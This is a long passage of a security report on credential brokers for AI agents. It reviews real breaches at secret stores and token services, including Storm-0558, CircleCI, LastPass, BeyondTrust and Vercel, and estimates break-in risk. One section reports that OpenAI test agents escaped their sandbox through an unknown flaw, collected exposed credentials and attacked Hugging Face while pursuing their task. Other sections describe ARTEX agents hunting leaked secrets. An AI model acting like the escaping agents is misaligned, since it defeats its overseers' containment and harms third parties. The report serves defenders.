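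An attacker who has a leaked access token may not need a flaw. GitGuardian also found n8n access tokens in public code on GitHub, and 321 of the 896 servers it could reach accepted at least one of them. Many of the tokens seemed to belong to owners or administrators, whose access would let an attacker use the stored credentials even on a fully updated server.

### What the flaws imply for break-in rates

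| Flaw | What an attacker needed | Affected versions or age | Fix | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault, certificates | One registered machine's private key | More than eight years | By August 2025 | Cyata mentions none |
| Vault, code execution | A privileged operator's account | About nine years | August 2025 | None on the day of disclosure |
| Conjur | Network access to a server with Amazon login | From version 1.19.5 | July 2025 | None that CyberArk knows of |
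| Entra actor tokens | A tenant of their own | Unknown | Three days after the report | None in Microsoft's records |
| Azure API Connections | An Azure account and the target's connection identifier | Unknown | About a week after the report | Gulbrandsrud mentions none |
| LiteLLM, key check | Network access | 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 | Version 1.83.7 | Attempts, but no confirmed theft |
| LiteLLM, agent tools | Network access and a made-up key | Before 1.84.0 | Version 1.84.0 | On CISA's list of exploited flaws |

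The lack of known attacks on Vault, Conjur and Entra is weak evidence that none happened. MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via Plugin Catalog Abuse* (2025), which covers the code-execution flaw in Vault, includes CISA's assessment that there had been no exploitation. CISA made that assessment on the day HashiCorp published its advisory, so it can't cover later attacks. CyberArk's customers run Conjur on their own servers, so CyberArk would usually learn of an attack only if a customer noticed it.

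Microsoft could check for misuse more easily because it runs Entra itself. But Mollema found that reading data with actor tokens left no logs for customers, so they have to rely on Microsoft to tell them whether it happened. Attackers had already used forged Microsoft tokens in at least one intrusion.

These cases aren't enough to estimate q, the loss model's yearly chance of a break-in at the broker, but they show that q can depend on p, the chance that an attacker hijacks an agent. An attacker who hijacks an agent can use a flaw like the one in Obot's gateway or Vault's certificate login to break into the broker.

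Attackers hijack ten of the example company's 1,000 agents in an average year. If each hijacker has a 5% chance of taking over the broker through such a flaw, the chance that at least one succeeds during the year is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%. That is well above 25%, the point at which a broker stops reducing the expected number of stolen secrets, and which is reached when about one hijacker in 35 can take over the broker. The 5% is an assumption and should be much lower for a company that installs updates quickly. But updates don't help against a flaw that nobody has reported, and some of Vault's flaws went unreported for more than eight years.

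If the company split its secrets among ten brokers that all ran Vault, the same flaws could compromise all ten. If five ran Vault and five ran Conjur, an attacker would need a way into each product, but in early 2025 both products had flaws that allowed this.

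## Incidents at cloud token services

Several of those flaws would have allowed attacks like the ones in 2020 and 2023, when attackers forged login tokens and used them to get into US government systems.

Attackers can abuse a token service by stealing the key that signs its tokens, stealing an issued token, or exploiting a careless trust policy (the rule that determines who can get a cloud role's temporary credentials). A stolen signing key does the most damage because the thief can create tokens with any name and expiry date.

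### A seven-year-old key

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to sign tokens that let it into mailboxes at 22 organizations. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US government panel that includes members from outside government, interviewed Microsoft and its main competitors. It links the group to the Chinese government and concludes that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

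Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as personal email, and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys infrequently and by hand, then stopped in 2021 after a manual replacement contributed to a major cloud outage. Microsoft had automated the process for business accounts but not yet for consumer accounts, and staff received no alert that an old key was still valid.

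The operators of a credential broker are also tempted to put off replacing a signing key, because a mistake during the replacement can stop every agent at once, while leaving the old key in place does no visible harm until someone steals it.

The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why business mailboxes accepted it too:

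1. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing the details of its consumer and business signing keys in one place, for apps that supported both kinds of account.
2. Microsoft also gave developers software that checked whether a token's signature was genuine. The software did not check whether the key was meant for that kind of account. Developers had to add that check themselves.
3. In 2022, the mail system switched to the shared list of keys. Its developers assumed that the software did both checks, so they didn't add the second one.
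4. From then on, a token signed with a consumer key could open a business mailbox.

The signature on each forged token was mathematically valid, so the attackers did not have to break any encryption. Microsoft's directory service had a similar flaw in how it handled the actor tokens that Mollema studied. It did not check which tenant a token came from.

With the key and this flaw, the group could open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The Board says the key could also have worked for other Microsoft applications and for outside applications that relied on Microsoft logins, although Microsoft is confident that the group used it only for email.

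The victims included the US State and Commerce Departments, the commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and a congressman. The group also got into 503 personal accounts connected with the 22 organizations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft believes the group kept its list of targets short to avoid detection, so the number of victims is a poor measure of how many accounts the key could have given access to.

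### How the State Department noticed

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the attack. The department's security team had bought a premium license that included a log of each time a program opened an email, and had written a rule to flag unusual programs. The rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, had given false alarms before. When it raised several alerts on 16 June 2023, the team investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day.

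Microsoft first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or infected someone's device. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, following Microsoft's early advice, spent two days collecting devices from British victims in case the attackers were stealing tokens from those devices. On 26 June, Microsoft realized that the tokens had been signed with the 2016 key and that its systems had not issued them.

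Most victims could not have found the attack themselves. The Commerce Department did not have the premium license, and when Microsoft switched on the extra log, the log recorded only new activity. Microsoft first dated the intrusion at the department to 21 June, but its later logs showed that the first access was on 6 June. The first message from Microsoft that the congressman, Don Bacon, noticed told him to change his password. Changing it would not have kept the attackers out, because a forged token works without a password.

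After Microsoft revoked the key, the group went back to phishing, which suggests it had lost its access. The key was old, and Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with it, so every token that carried its signature was a forgery. This let Microsoft identify the victims with some confidence. If the group had stolen a key in daily use, investigators would have had to separate forged tokens from genuine ones, and revoking the key would have interrupted legitimate users.

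### How the group got the key

When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. It had investigated 46 theories, which ranged from a dishonest insider to a quantum computer that could break the encryption.

In September 2023, Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation of how the group got the key. In this account, a signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, which by mistake included the key. Staff moved the copy to a less protected network to study the crash, and the group took it from there using an engineer's account. Two months after publishing this explanation, Microsoft told the Board that it had found no copy of the memory that contained the key. It did not correct the public post until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

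The corrected post keeps the rest of the theory, that staff errors let the key out of the secure environment and that the group reached it through the engineer's account. The theory is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it, and Microsoft has no log of the theft because it had not kept records for long enough.

The Board considers an unexplained theft much more serious than one the company can explain. If the company doesn't know how the thief got the old key, it can't be sure that the new one is safe. The Board also says it is still unclear whether the group took other keys. It recommends that cloud providers log all access to signing keys and keep those logs for at least two years after a key expires.

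According to the Board, industry researchers link the group to an earlier attack on this kind of target, the 2011 breach of the security company RSA. Attackers stole the secret keys behind login-code devices that tens of millions of people used. The loss model treats q, the yearly chance of a break-in at the broker, as independent of what the broker holds. But valuable keys attract capable and patient attackers, so q probably rises as a company moves more of its secrets into one broker.

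### Forged logins in the SolarWinds campaign

The 2023 attackers needed Microsoft's validation flaw to open business mailboxes, but those behind the 2020 SolarWinds campaign, named after the software supplier whose updates they had tampered with, did not need such a flaw.

Mascellino reports in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (2026) that the attackers took over Active Directory Federation Services, Microsoft software that organizations run themselves to vouch for their employees to other services. It produces SAML assertions, signed statements that a particular person has logged in. A cloud service that receives one checks the signature and lets the person in, assuming the employer has already checked the password and any second factor. The attackers forged these assertions, so they needed neither a password nor a second factor.

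Mascellino says this happened at thousands of organizations, including federal agencies. The article gives no breakdown, so the figure may include organizations that the wider campaign affected in other ways.

The same technique could defeat human approval in a broker. In Hartman's design, a person must log in again with a second factor before the broker grants a destructive request. If the broker relies on the company's login system to confirm the new login, an attacker who can forge that system's statements can also forge the approval.

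*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft of federal guidance, describes a way to prevent this. A service can register a security key for each user and check it directly, instead of relying only on the login system. Galluzzo and Regenscheid expect most services not to do this, because it is inconvenient for users. The inconvenience seems worthwhile for a broker, since it has few administrators and an attacker who impersonated one could do a lot of damage.

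### Trust policies that admit the wrong caller

An attacker doesn't have to forge anything if a trust policy is too broad. Suppose the example company tests its software on an outside service, which gives each test job a signed token that names the customer and project. To use a cloud role that the company has set up for its own jobs, a job sends its token to Amazon's token service, STS, which checks the token against the role's trust policy and returns temporary credentials.

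If the trust policy checks only that the testing service signed the token, any other customer of that service can get the role's credentials by running their own job. STS issues the credentials because the token is genuine and meets the policy the company wrote.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid say a token must identify its issuer, its subject (the user or program it describes) and its audience (the service it is meant for). A trust policy for an outside issuer should check all three. In this example, the policy has to specify the company's own project as the subject, because strangers' tokens could have the same audience and pass that check.

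Short-lived credentials don't help much against this mistake, since the stranger can ask for new ones, but they do help with recovery. Once the company corrects the policy, the stranger can't get new credentials, and those already issued soon expire.

A broad trust policy can also let a hijacked agent bypass the broker's checks. If a role is meant for the broker but its policy accepts any program in the company's cloud account, the agent can get the same credentials directly from STS. The request would not appear in the broker's log, although it might appear in Amazon's own records.

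Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, explains that cloud providers must protect their signing keys and issue tokens securely, while customers manage access policies and review permissions. The example company could fix its trust policy in minutes, but Microsoft's customers could do nothing about the stolen key until Microsoft revoked it.

### Tokens stolen after the service issues them

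Storm-0558 had also used a stolen token two years earlier. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft believes the group compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft bought in 2020, before Microsoft gave the engineer credentials for its corporate network. The group captured a login token and reused it to enter the network as the engineer. It had access at some point between April and August 2021 and looked for documents about identity systems.

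Microsoft suspects that this intrusion led to the theft of the signing key, but it has no direct evidence. If Microsoft is right, one stolen employee token eventually gave the group access to mailboxes around the world.

Short lifetimes are more useful against this kind of theft, because a token copied from a device stops working when it expires. But an attacker who still controls the device can copy the next one.

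The Board describes how AWS reduces the risk. A customer's program uses a secret key to derive a signing key and signs each request with it, instead of sending a bearer token. The signature authorizes only that action, so someone who intercepts the request can't use it to do anything else. But an attacker who copies the secret key from the program's memory can sign new requests until the credentials expire. This also applies to the temporary STS credentials that an agent receives in a minting design.

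The Board based its description on a briefing by AWS. The Board was investigating an intrusion at Microsoft, so its report explains how AWS's system is designed but isn't evidence of how well STS has resisted attacks.

### What changed afterwards

Between 24 June and 3 July 2023, Microsoft revoked the stolen key, replaced its other signing keys and fixed the mail system. It issued the new keys from its business infrastructure, which it considered safer. It also updated its software for developers to check automatically whether a key is valid for the type of account.

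The Board recommended a longer list of protections, each already in use by at least one large cloud provider. The table applies five of them to a broker.

| Protection | Effect on the 2023 attack | Use in a credential broker |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic replacement of signing keys, for example monthly | The 2016 key would not have worked in 2023 | Limits how long a stolen signing key works |
| A separate key for each customer | A stolen key would have opened one customer's accounts | Separate keys for teams or target services |
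| A record of every token issued, which services check | Services would have rejected the forged tokens | Practical for tokens that the broker checks itself |
| Signing keys in isolated hardware | The key would have been harder to steal | Protects signing keys, but not API keys that the broker has to send |
| Tokens tied to a request or session | Little direct effect, because the forger could tie a token to their own session | Protects tokens stolen from agents |

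The Board says every protection on its list would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the attack. The main benefit it identifies for tied tokens is that investigators would have spent less time looking for stolen ones. Google already kept a record of issued tokens. The Board notes that keeping such a record does not work with outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins, which is a serious limit for a broker whose agents mostly call services such as Slack and GitHub.

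The US government also wrote guidance on protecting tokens. It added requirements for login systems and token services to its main catalog of security controls in November 2023, and NIST (2026) announced the final version of a detailed guide, IR 8587, on 15 September 2026. Mascellino summarizes its main recommendations:

- Tokens should last no more than an hour, and services must reject expired ones.
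- Organizations should replace signing keys at least every 90 days in high-impact systems, where a breach would do the most harm, and at least once a year elsewhere.
- In moderate- and high-impact systems, signing keys must stay in hardware-backed or isolated storage, and not permanently on the servers that use them. High-impact systems must also do the signing in an isolated environment.
- Each key should cover the smallest sensible area. A key from outside the government's authorized systems must not sign tokens inside them.
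- Services must reject any token that does not name its audience.

The rule about keys from outside the government's systems addresses the mistake that let a consumer key open State Department mailboxes. In the draft, Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommended replacing a key every 30 days if a cloud provider used it for several customers, every three months if it served one customer, and every year if an organization ran the system itself. If Mascellino's summary is complete, the schedule is now less demanding for shared keys, which a provider could keep for 90 days, or for a year if the system isn't high-impact. Shared keys are the most dangerous to lose, so the draft's approach seems better.

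The guide is voluntary and applies to only part of what a broker does. According to Pogorelec, it mainly covers tokens that a service signs with a private key and others check with the matching public key. Ordinary API keys, which may make up much of a broker's store, are not signed tokens of this kind. Mascellino says the guide applies to AI agents that use signed tokens but leaves out the wider risks of giving agents access. NIST and CISA are still working on guidelines for those wider risks.

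### Why short lifetimes don't stop a forger

Brokers that mint tokens keep them short-lived to limit the damage from a hijacked agent. This protection fails if the attacker can create tokens, because they can make a new one whenever the last one expires.

Suppose the example company adopts the future version of CB4A, in which target services accept tokens that the broker signs. Each token lasts 60 seconds, and the company replaces the signing key every 90 days. An attacker who steals a token from an agent can use it for at most a minute. An attacker who copies the signing key at a random time can use it for another 45 days on average, or 64,800 times as long. Cutting the token lifetime to 30 seconds would not reduce how long an attacker could use the key.

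Replacing the key every 30 days would reduce the average time a stolen key keeps working to 15 days. That is shorter than the six weeks or more that Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes, but a capable attacker can still do a lot in two weeks. Replacement also helps only if the attacker can't steal the next key in the same way.

Short token lifetimes make it easier to retire a signing key. After the broker switches to a new key, services have to keep accepting the old one until the last genuine token signed with it expires. With 60-second tokens, they can stop after a minute. If tokens lasted a week, the company would have to choose between accepting a possibly stolen key for another week and cutting off agents that hold valid tokens. Short lifetimes help only if services then stop accepting the old key. Microsoft had stopped signing with its 2016 key, but its services still accepted tokens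 signed with it.

If the signing key is kept in hardware, an intruder can use it only during the break-in, but in that time they could sign thousands of tokens with start times spread over the coming weeks. Each token would last only 60 seconds and would look normal once it became valid. The company therefore has to replace the signing key after a break-in, even if the key never left the hardware.

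Today's minting brokers have a milder version of the problem. A thief with a signing key can forge tokens without contacting the token service, but a thief with a master secret has to request them from another company's token service, which can record the requests and refuse them once the master secret is canceled.

Galluzzo says in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that a stolen signing key makes attacks much more difficult to detect and deal with. The broker's audit log would have no record of a forged token, because the broker never issued it. To find the forgery, the company would have to compare the broker's list of issued tokens with access records from the services that received tokens. The State Department detected Storm-0558's intrusion through such an access record.

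## Incidents at secrets managers and other secret stores

Microsoft ended the 2023 forgeries by revoking one key, but after a theft from a secret store, someone has to replace every stolen secret at the service that accepts it. If the store belongs to a provider with many customers, the customers have to do most of that work.

Attackers got into four such providers between 2022 and 2024. Like a hosted broker, each provider held credentials, or control over accounts, for many customers, though none ran a credential broker for AI agents.

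### CircleCI

CircleCI automatically builds and tests its customers' software. This requires access to their code, and often to the systems where the finished software will run, so customers store tokens, keys and environment variables with CircleCI.

According to SecurityWeek, the attack began on 16 December 2022, when malware infected a CircleCI engineer's laptop. The engineer had already logged in with a second factor, and the malware stole the session cookie, which a browser sends to prove its user has logged in. The attacker used the cookie to impersonate the engineer from another location. CircleCI's technology chief explained in Help Net Security's *CircleCI breach post-mortem* that the engineer's regular duties included generating access tokens for production systems. The attacker could therefore reach the databases that held customers' secrets.

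CircleCI believes the attacker explored its systems on 19 December and copied the data three days later. The data was encrypted on disk, but the attacker also took encryption keys from a running process, so CircleCI had to assume that the attacker could read everything. Encryption in HashiCorp's Vault also can't protect data from an attacker who takes the keys from the running process.

CircleCI learned of suspicious activity on 29 December 2022, a week after the theft. Two days later it began replacing its customers' GitHub tokens for them. On 4 January 2023, 13 days after the theft, it discovered the malware, shut off the engineer's access and urged customers to replace their other secrets.

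The second factor didn't help because the attacker got in after the login. At a credential broker, an employee who can issue production tokens has much the same power as the credential delivery point, so the employee's laptop needs similar protection.

### LastPass

LastPass makes a password manager, which keeps a person's logins in an encrypted vault that opens with a master password. In 2022, attackers copied a backup of its customers' vaults. *LastPass security incident reported* (Murray, 2023), a notice from MIT's IT department, explains that usernames, passwords and notes in the vaults were encrypted but website addresses were not. The attackers could see which customers had accounts at, say, a cryptocurrency exchange, and attack those vaults first. According to the security company Uptycs, the backups also contained API secrets and the secrets that LastPass used to connect to other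 companies' services.

In August 2022, attackers broke into LastPass's development environment. The company told SecurityWeek that, before its staff finished resetting credentials, the attackers used what they had learned to break in again. The second intrusion lasted from 12 August to 26 October.

Only four engineers had the decryption keys the attackers needed to read the backups, according to Dark Reading (2023). The attackers targeted one of them at home, using a flaw in a media player on the engineer's personal computer to install a keylogger, which records what someone types. LastPass, quoted in SecurityWeek, said the keylogger captured the engineer's master password after the engineer had passed multi-factor authentication. The attackers then opened the engineer's work vault, which was stored in LastPass's own product.

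LastPass had alerts switched on, but the attackers were using valid credentials, so their activity didn't stand out. According to a decision by the OIPC, the privacy regulator in Alberta, Canada, the attackers copied five parts of the vault database between 8 and 22 September. LastPass concluded on 27 November, 66 days after the copying ended, that they had probably reached customer data, and confirmed the theft of the vaults on 15 December.

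LastPass's encryption of the backups failed because the attackers had the keys. The customers' own encryption was stronger, since the attackers still had to guess each master password, but they could do so on their own computers with no lockout or time limit. Changing a master password afterwards did not protect the stolen copy, so customers with weak master passwords had to change every password in their vaults.

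Password managers slow down guessing by running the master password through a calculation many times before using the result as a key. Murray's notice revised the recommended number of repetitions in March 2023. A higher number makes each guess take more computation, but again only for copies stolen after the increase.

MakeUseOf reports that an alleged theft of $53,000 in Bitcoin after the breach led to a class action. Such claims are hard to prove or refute because guessing a password offline leaves no log, and a victim may have kept the same secret somewhere else.

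A broker can't easily copy the protection that LastPass's customers had. It has to use its secrets without a person typing a password, so it must be able to decrypt them itself. If an attacker stole a broker's backup and its decryption keys together, they could read the secrets without guessing a password.

### Hugging Face Spaces

Hugging Face hosts AI models, datasets and small applications called Spaces. A developer can store secrets for a Space, such as the API key it needs to call a paid service. The Space receives these secrets as environment variables (Security Boulevard, 2024), which is also how many AI agents get theirs.

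In 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to its Spaces platform and said it suspected that the intruder had accessed some of the secrets stored there. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* dates the detection to the week before the announcement, but it is unclear when the access began or how many users were affected.

It is also unclear how the intruder got in. Security Boulevard reports that in December 2023 researchers told Hugging Face about two serious flaws in Gradio, a toolkit that many Spaces use, which let outsiders read files on an application's server. On Linux, a program's environment variables also appear as a file, so such a flaw can expose them. Nobody has shown that the 2024 intruder used either flaw. If the intruder did, encrypting the stored secrets would not have protected them, because the running application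 has them in plain text.

A developer who couldn't tell whether the intruder had reached a particular secret had to treat it as stolen. Better records could have reduced the number of secrets in doubt. A broker designed as a proxy can log every use of a secret, whereas a platform that gives an application its secrets at startup has no record of who reads them afterward. But the proxy's log would not show an intruder reading secrets directly from the broker's memory.

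### BeyondTrust

BeyondTrust sells software that controls administrators' access to computers. Its Remote Support product, which it also hosts for customers, lets a technician operate someone else's machine remotely. In December 2024, attackers used a stolen API key belonging to the hosted service.

The key could be used to reset the passwords of local accounts in the application, according to BeyondTrust's bulletin, quoted in TechTarget's *BeyondTrust SaaS instances breached in cyber attack*. The attackers could therefore set a new password and log in without reading or decrypting the customer's existing one. Someone who takes over a broker's administrator console has similar power.

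BeyondTrust traced the theft of the key to a flaw in another company's application that gave the attackers access to one of BeyondTrust's AWS accounts. They used the key against 17 customers, according to Cybersecurity Help's *BeyondTrust December 2024 breach linked to compromised infrastructure API key*. The US Treasury was one of them. Beyond Identity, a login-security company, attributes that breach to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

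On 2 December, BeyondTrust noticed unusual behavior at one customer, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Three days later it established that the attackers had reached several customers. CRN's *BeyondTrust Discloses Compromise Of Remote Support Software* adds that the company revoked the key, notified the customers it knew were affected and suspended their systems that same day. BeyondTrust's response was much faster than LastPass's, but these dates don't show how long the attackers had held the key.

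Revoking one key stopped further password resets, but the 17 customers still had to check their local accounts and anything the attackers could have reached through those accounts. WA SOC's *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025), from the Western Australian government's cybersecurity center, advised administrators to look for the signs of intrusion that BeyondTrust had published. If each customer's system had accepted only its own key, as the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended for signing keys, the attackers would have needed 17 keys to reach all 17 customers.

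BeyondTrust also found and fixed two flaws in its products during the investigation. It did not describe either as exploited, but CISA soon added one to its list of exploited flaws. A customer reading only BeyondTrust's notices could have underestimated how urgent the fixes were.

### Attackers with AI agents

In the 2022 LastPass case, people spent weeks working toward the backups. By late 2026, attackers were giving much of this work to AI agents. One of their tools was ARTEX, which a Chinese developer published on GitHub in July 2026 for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. According to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), the user names a target and a goal, one agent chooses the next step, and other agents run the tools and add the results to a shared map. The developer stopped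 publishing the code on 8 October, but by then people had made more than 12,000 copies.

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used ARTEX, including Salt Typhoon and Storm-0940. IntelFusions describes Storm-0940 as aligned with the Chinese state and reports that, in October, an attacker whose activity overlapped with that of Storm-0940 used ARTEX to probe login systems at software suppliers. Suppliers, like hosted brokers, are attractive targets because one break-in may give an attacker access to many customers.

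Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes how attackers also used ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets that people had left in public. Programs use these secrets to prove their identity to a login service. Jones (2026) reports in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* that, starting on 28 October, attackers at one internet address used such secrets to sign in to organizations' Microsoft accounts. In at least one case, the attackers took data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's hosted secrets manager.

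That theft reportedly took five minutes. The figure comes from Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), a sponsored article by a GitGuardian employee that retells Microsoft's findings:

1. The agent searched public code on GitHub and found a leaked secret for an application.
2. It signed in to Entra ID as that application.
3. Five minutes after the search began, it started taking data from the Key Vault.
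4. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface. About 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right one, without human help.

The five minutes are counted from the start of the search. By then, the secret may have been on GitHub for years, as many of the working secrets that GitGuardian tracks have been. Regular rotation would have helped if it had happened before the search, but once the search began, the owner had almost no time to react. Even an organization that noticed at once might need far longer than five minutes to recover, since the example company's three-person team would take about two working days to replace 200 secrets.

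The vault's encryption did not protect the secrets because the application had permission to read them. The owner then had to replace the leaked application secret and every credential in the vault that the application could read.

A broker could have kept the application's secret out of the code. But if the broker's own credential for its secrets manager is an ordinary secret, a developer could leak it in the same way, and an attacker who found it would get every secret the broker can read. A company should replace that credential with a hardware-held key before replacing any others, if the secrets manager accepts one.

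GitGuardian has counted about 45 attack frameworks of this kind, including variants, and only four come with a dedicated secrets scanner. The others can run commands and fetch web pages, which the company says is enough to find secrets. According to Help Net Security, the FBI reported that some intrusions with ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

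Hugging Face suffered a second intrusion in July 2026, and this time it could explain how the intruder got in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that AI agents carried out entirely. The agents used a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's dataset-processing software to run their code on one of its machines.

The agents then gained control of the underlying server, collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and computing clusters, and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found that they had reached some internal datasets and several credentials that its services used, but it found no tampering with public models. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data.

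Hugging Face does not say whether the stolen credentials were encrypted in storage, but encryption would probably have made little difference once the agents controlled the server.

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion in the week of the disclosure. The company then changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response. It revoked the affected credentials, started replacing others as a precaution, and recommended that users replace their access tokens too.

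Hugging Face went through more than 17,000 recorded events to work out which credentials the agents had touched. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A company that plans to use AI to investigate a broker break-in should set up a model on its own machines beforehand, because the logs might contain secrets that still work.

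Hugging Face didn't yet know that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. According to OpenAI, the agents escaped from their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a store for software packages, and attacked Hugging Face while trying to solve the test. They also used credentials that other organizations had left publicly exposed. OpenAI says it did not intend any of this. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, also saw "no malicious intent".

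These agents went looking for credentials because credentials were useful for their task, not because of a prompt injection. In the loss model, p, the yearly chance that an agent is hijacked, should therefore also cover agents that start misusing access on their own. A broker can limit the requests such an agent is allowed to make, but the agent may also attack the broker, and these agents were able to find new flaws in the software around them.

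### How the attackers reached the secrets

In every case where the way in is known, the attackers got around the encryption without breaking it. They also mostly did not rely on the kind of flaw that Cyata found in Vault and Conjur, where the store accepts a false identity. At CircleCI, LastPass and the Azure customer, the store or login system accepted genuine but stolen credentials. At BeyondTrust and Hugging Face, the attackers started in other software and found credentials from there.

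GitGuardian similarly argues that although the attacker in the July 2026 intrusion was new, it relied on old problems such as permanent access for automated services, secrets left in code, and weak separation between internal systems. GitGuardian sells products for some of these problems, but Hugging Face's own account supports at least the last point, since code on a machine that processed strangers' data could reach credentials for several clusters.

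A security review of a broker's code would therefore miss much of the risk. Suppose four engineers can reach everything in the broker, the same number who had LastPass's backup keys. If each engineer has a 1% chance per year that an attacker takes over their computer and uses it to reach the secrets, the yearly chance of at least one such breach is 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%. That is nearly four times the loss model's figure for the whole broker. With 29 such engineers, the chance would pass the model's break-even level of 25%.

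Requiring two engineers to approve any access to the secrets would help a great deal. If takeovers were independent, the chance of an attacker controlling at least two of the four computers in the same year would be about 0.06%. The real chance is probably higher, because an attacker who needs two engineers will target two, much as LastPass's attackers targeted one of the four people with the keys, and because the engineers may all use the same software. Even so, the attacker would have to take over two computers before anyone noticed.

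### Why the cases don't give a break-in rate

The loss model assumes a value for q, the yearly chance of a break-in at the broker. A measured value would be useful, but calculating it requires the number of break-ins and the number of stores attackers could have broken into, and nobody has either number.

The incidents at CircleCI, LastPass and BeyondTrust and the two at Hugging Face make five from 2022 to 2026. If these were the only public break-ins at providers of this kind, and there are 100 such providers, the rate is 5 ÷ (100 × 5) = 1% a year. With 1,000 providers, it is 0.1%. If only one break-in in five becomes public, the two rates rise to 5% and 0.5%. The same five cases therefore fit rates from 0.1% to 5% a year, a 50-fold range, and the count leaves out other public incidents.

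Public cases also come mostly from companies that store secrets for their customers. CircleCI had to tell its customers about the theft because only they could replace many of the stolen secrets. A company that loses secrets from its own internal vault can often replace them without making the theft public. The record is therefore better evidence about hosted brokers than about a broker that a company runs for its own agents. Hosted services probably also attract more attackers, so applying their break-in rate to a private broker could overstate the risk.

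The detection times are biased in the other direction because they come only from thefts that somebody noticed. LastPass took more than two months to notice its theft, even with alerts switched on. The operator of a store with poorer logs might never detect a theft, especially one by an employee with a legitimate reason to open the store.

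## Incidents at services that hold tokens for AI agents

Many AI products keep their customers' OAuth tokens so that an assistant or agent can send an email or update a sales record while the customer is away. In 2025 and 2026, attackers stole such tokens from four companies, and researchers found a way into a fifth. Composio, one of the four, sells credential brokering to companies that build agents, so its May 2026 breach is the closest real case to the broker break-in in the loss model.

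### From Context.ai to Vercel

In June 2025, the startup Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a workspace where agents built documents and presentations and could act in a user's other accounts. Vercel, a company that hosts websites and other software, was not a customer, but at least one of its employees signed up with a work account. The attack went roughly as follows:

1. In February 2026, malware called Lumma Stealer infected a Context.ai employee's laptop and collected credentials, including access to the company's Amazon cloud. Maida (2026), in *The Vercel Breach*, takes this from the security company Hudson Rock.
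2. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, told one customer and shut the environment down.
3. Before the shutdown, the intruder had probably copied users' OAuth tokens. Context.ai learned this only in April, partly from Vercel.
4. The attacker used one token to take over the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account. The employee had granted the app "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings apparently let employees do that.
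5. From the Google account, the attacker got into the employee's Vercel account and then into internal systems, where they decrypted customers' environment variables.

Information about the later steps comes from the two companies. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) confirms the intrusion in its cloud but says only that the attacker "likely" took tokens and "appears" to have used one at Vercel. Vercel (2026) confirms the account takeover and what followed.

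Neither company mentions an infected laptop, so the account of that first step comes from outside researchers. Trend Micro dated the start of the incident to around June 2024 in an early version of its analysis, but later revised this to around February 2026, with the Lumma Stealer infection.

It is also unclear how the attacker used a token to take control of an account. An OAuth token normally lets a program make requests, but not log in to a website as the user. If the token gave access to the user's mailbox, the attacker could have used it to get a sign-in link, which many services send by email. Composio later found that its attacker had done this with employees' Gmail tokens, but nobody has shown that it happened at Vercel.

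Vercel misleadingly calls the stolen variables "non-sensitive" because customers had not marked them as sensitive, but they could include API keys, database passwords and signing keys. Vercel hasn't said how many customers lost variables, and it found a few more affected accounts when it widened its search. It warned customers that deleting a project would not cancel the keys stored in it. Arcade (2026), a company that sells a credential broker, reports that someone offered the data for sale for $2 million.

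A credential broker at Vercel would not have prevented this if employees could still connect their work accounts to outside apps, because the employee gave the token directly to Context.ai. A company that installs a broker also needs to block such connections. Vercel says the attack on Context.ai's Google app may have affected hundreds of users at many organizations.

### Drift, Klue and their customers' Salesforce data

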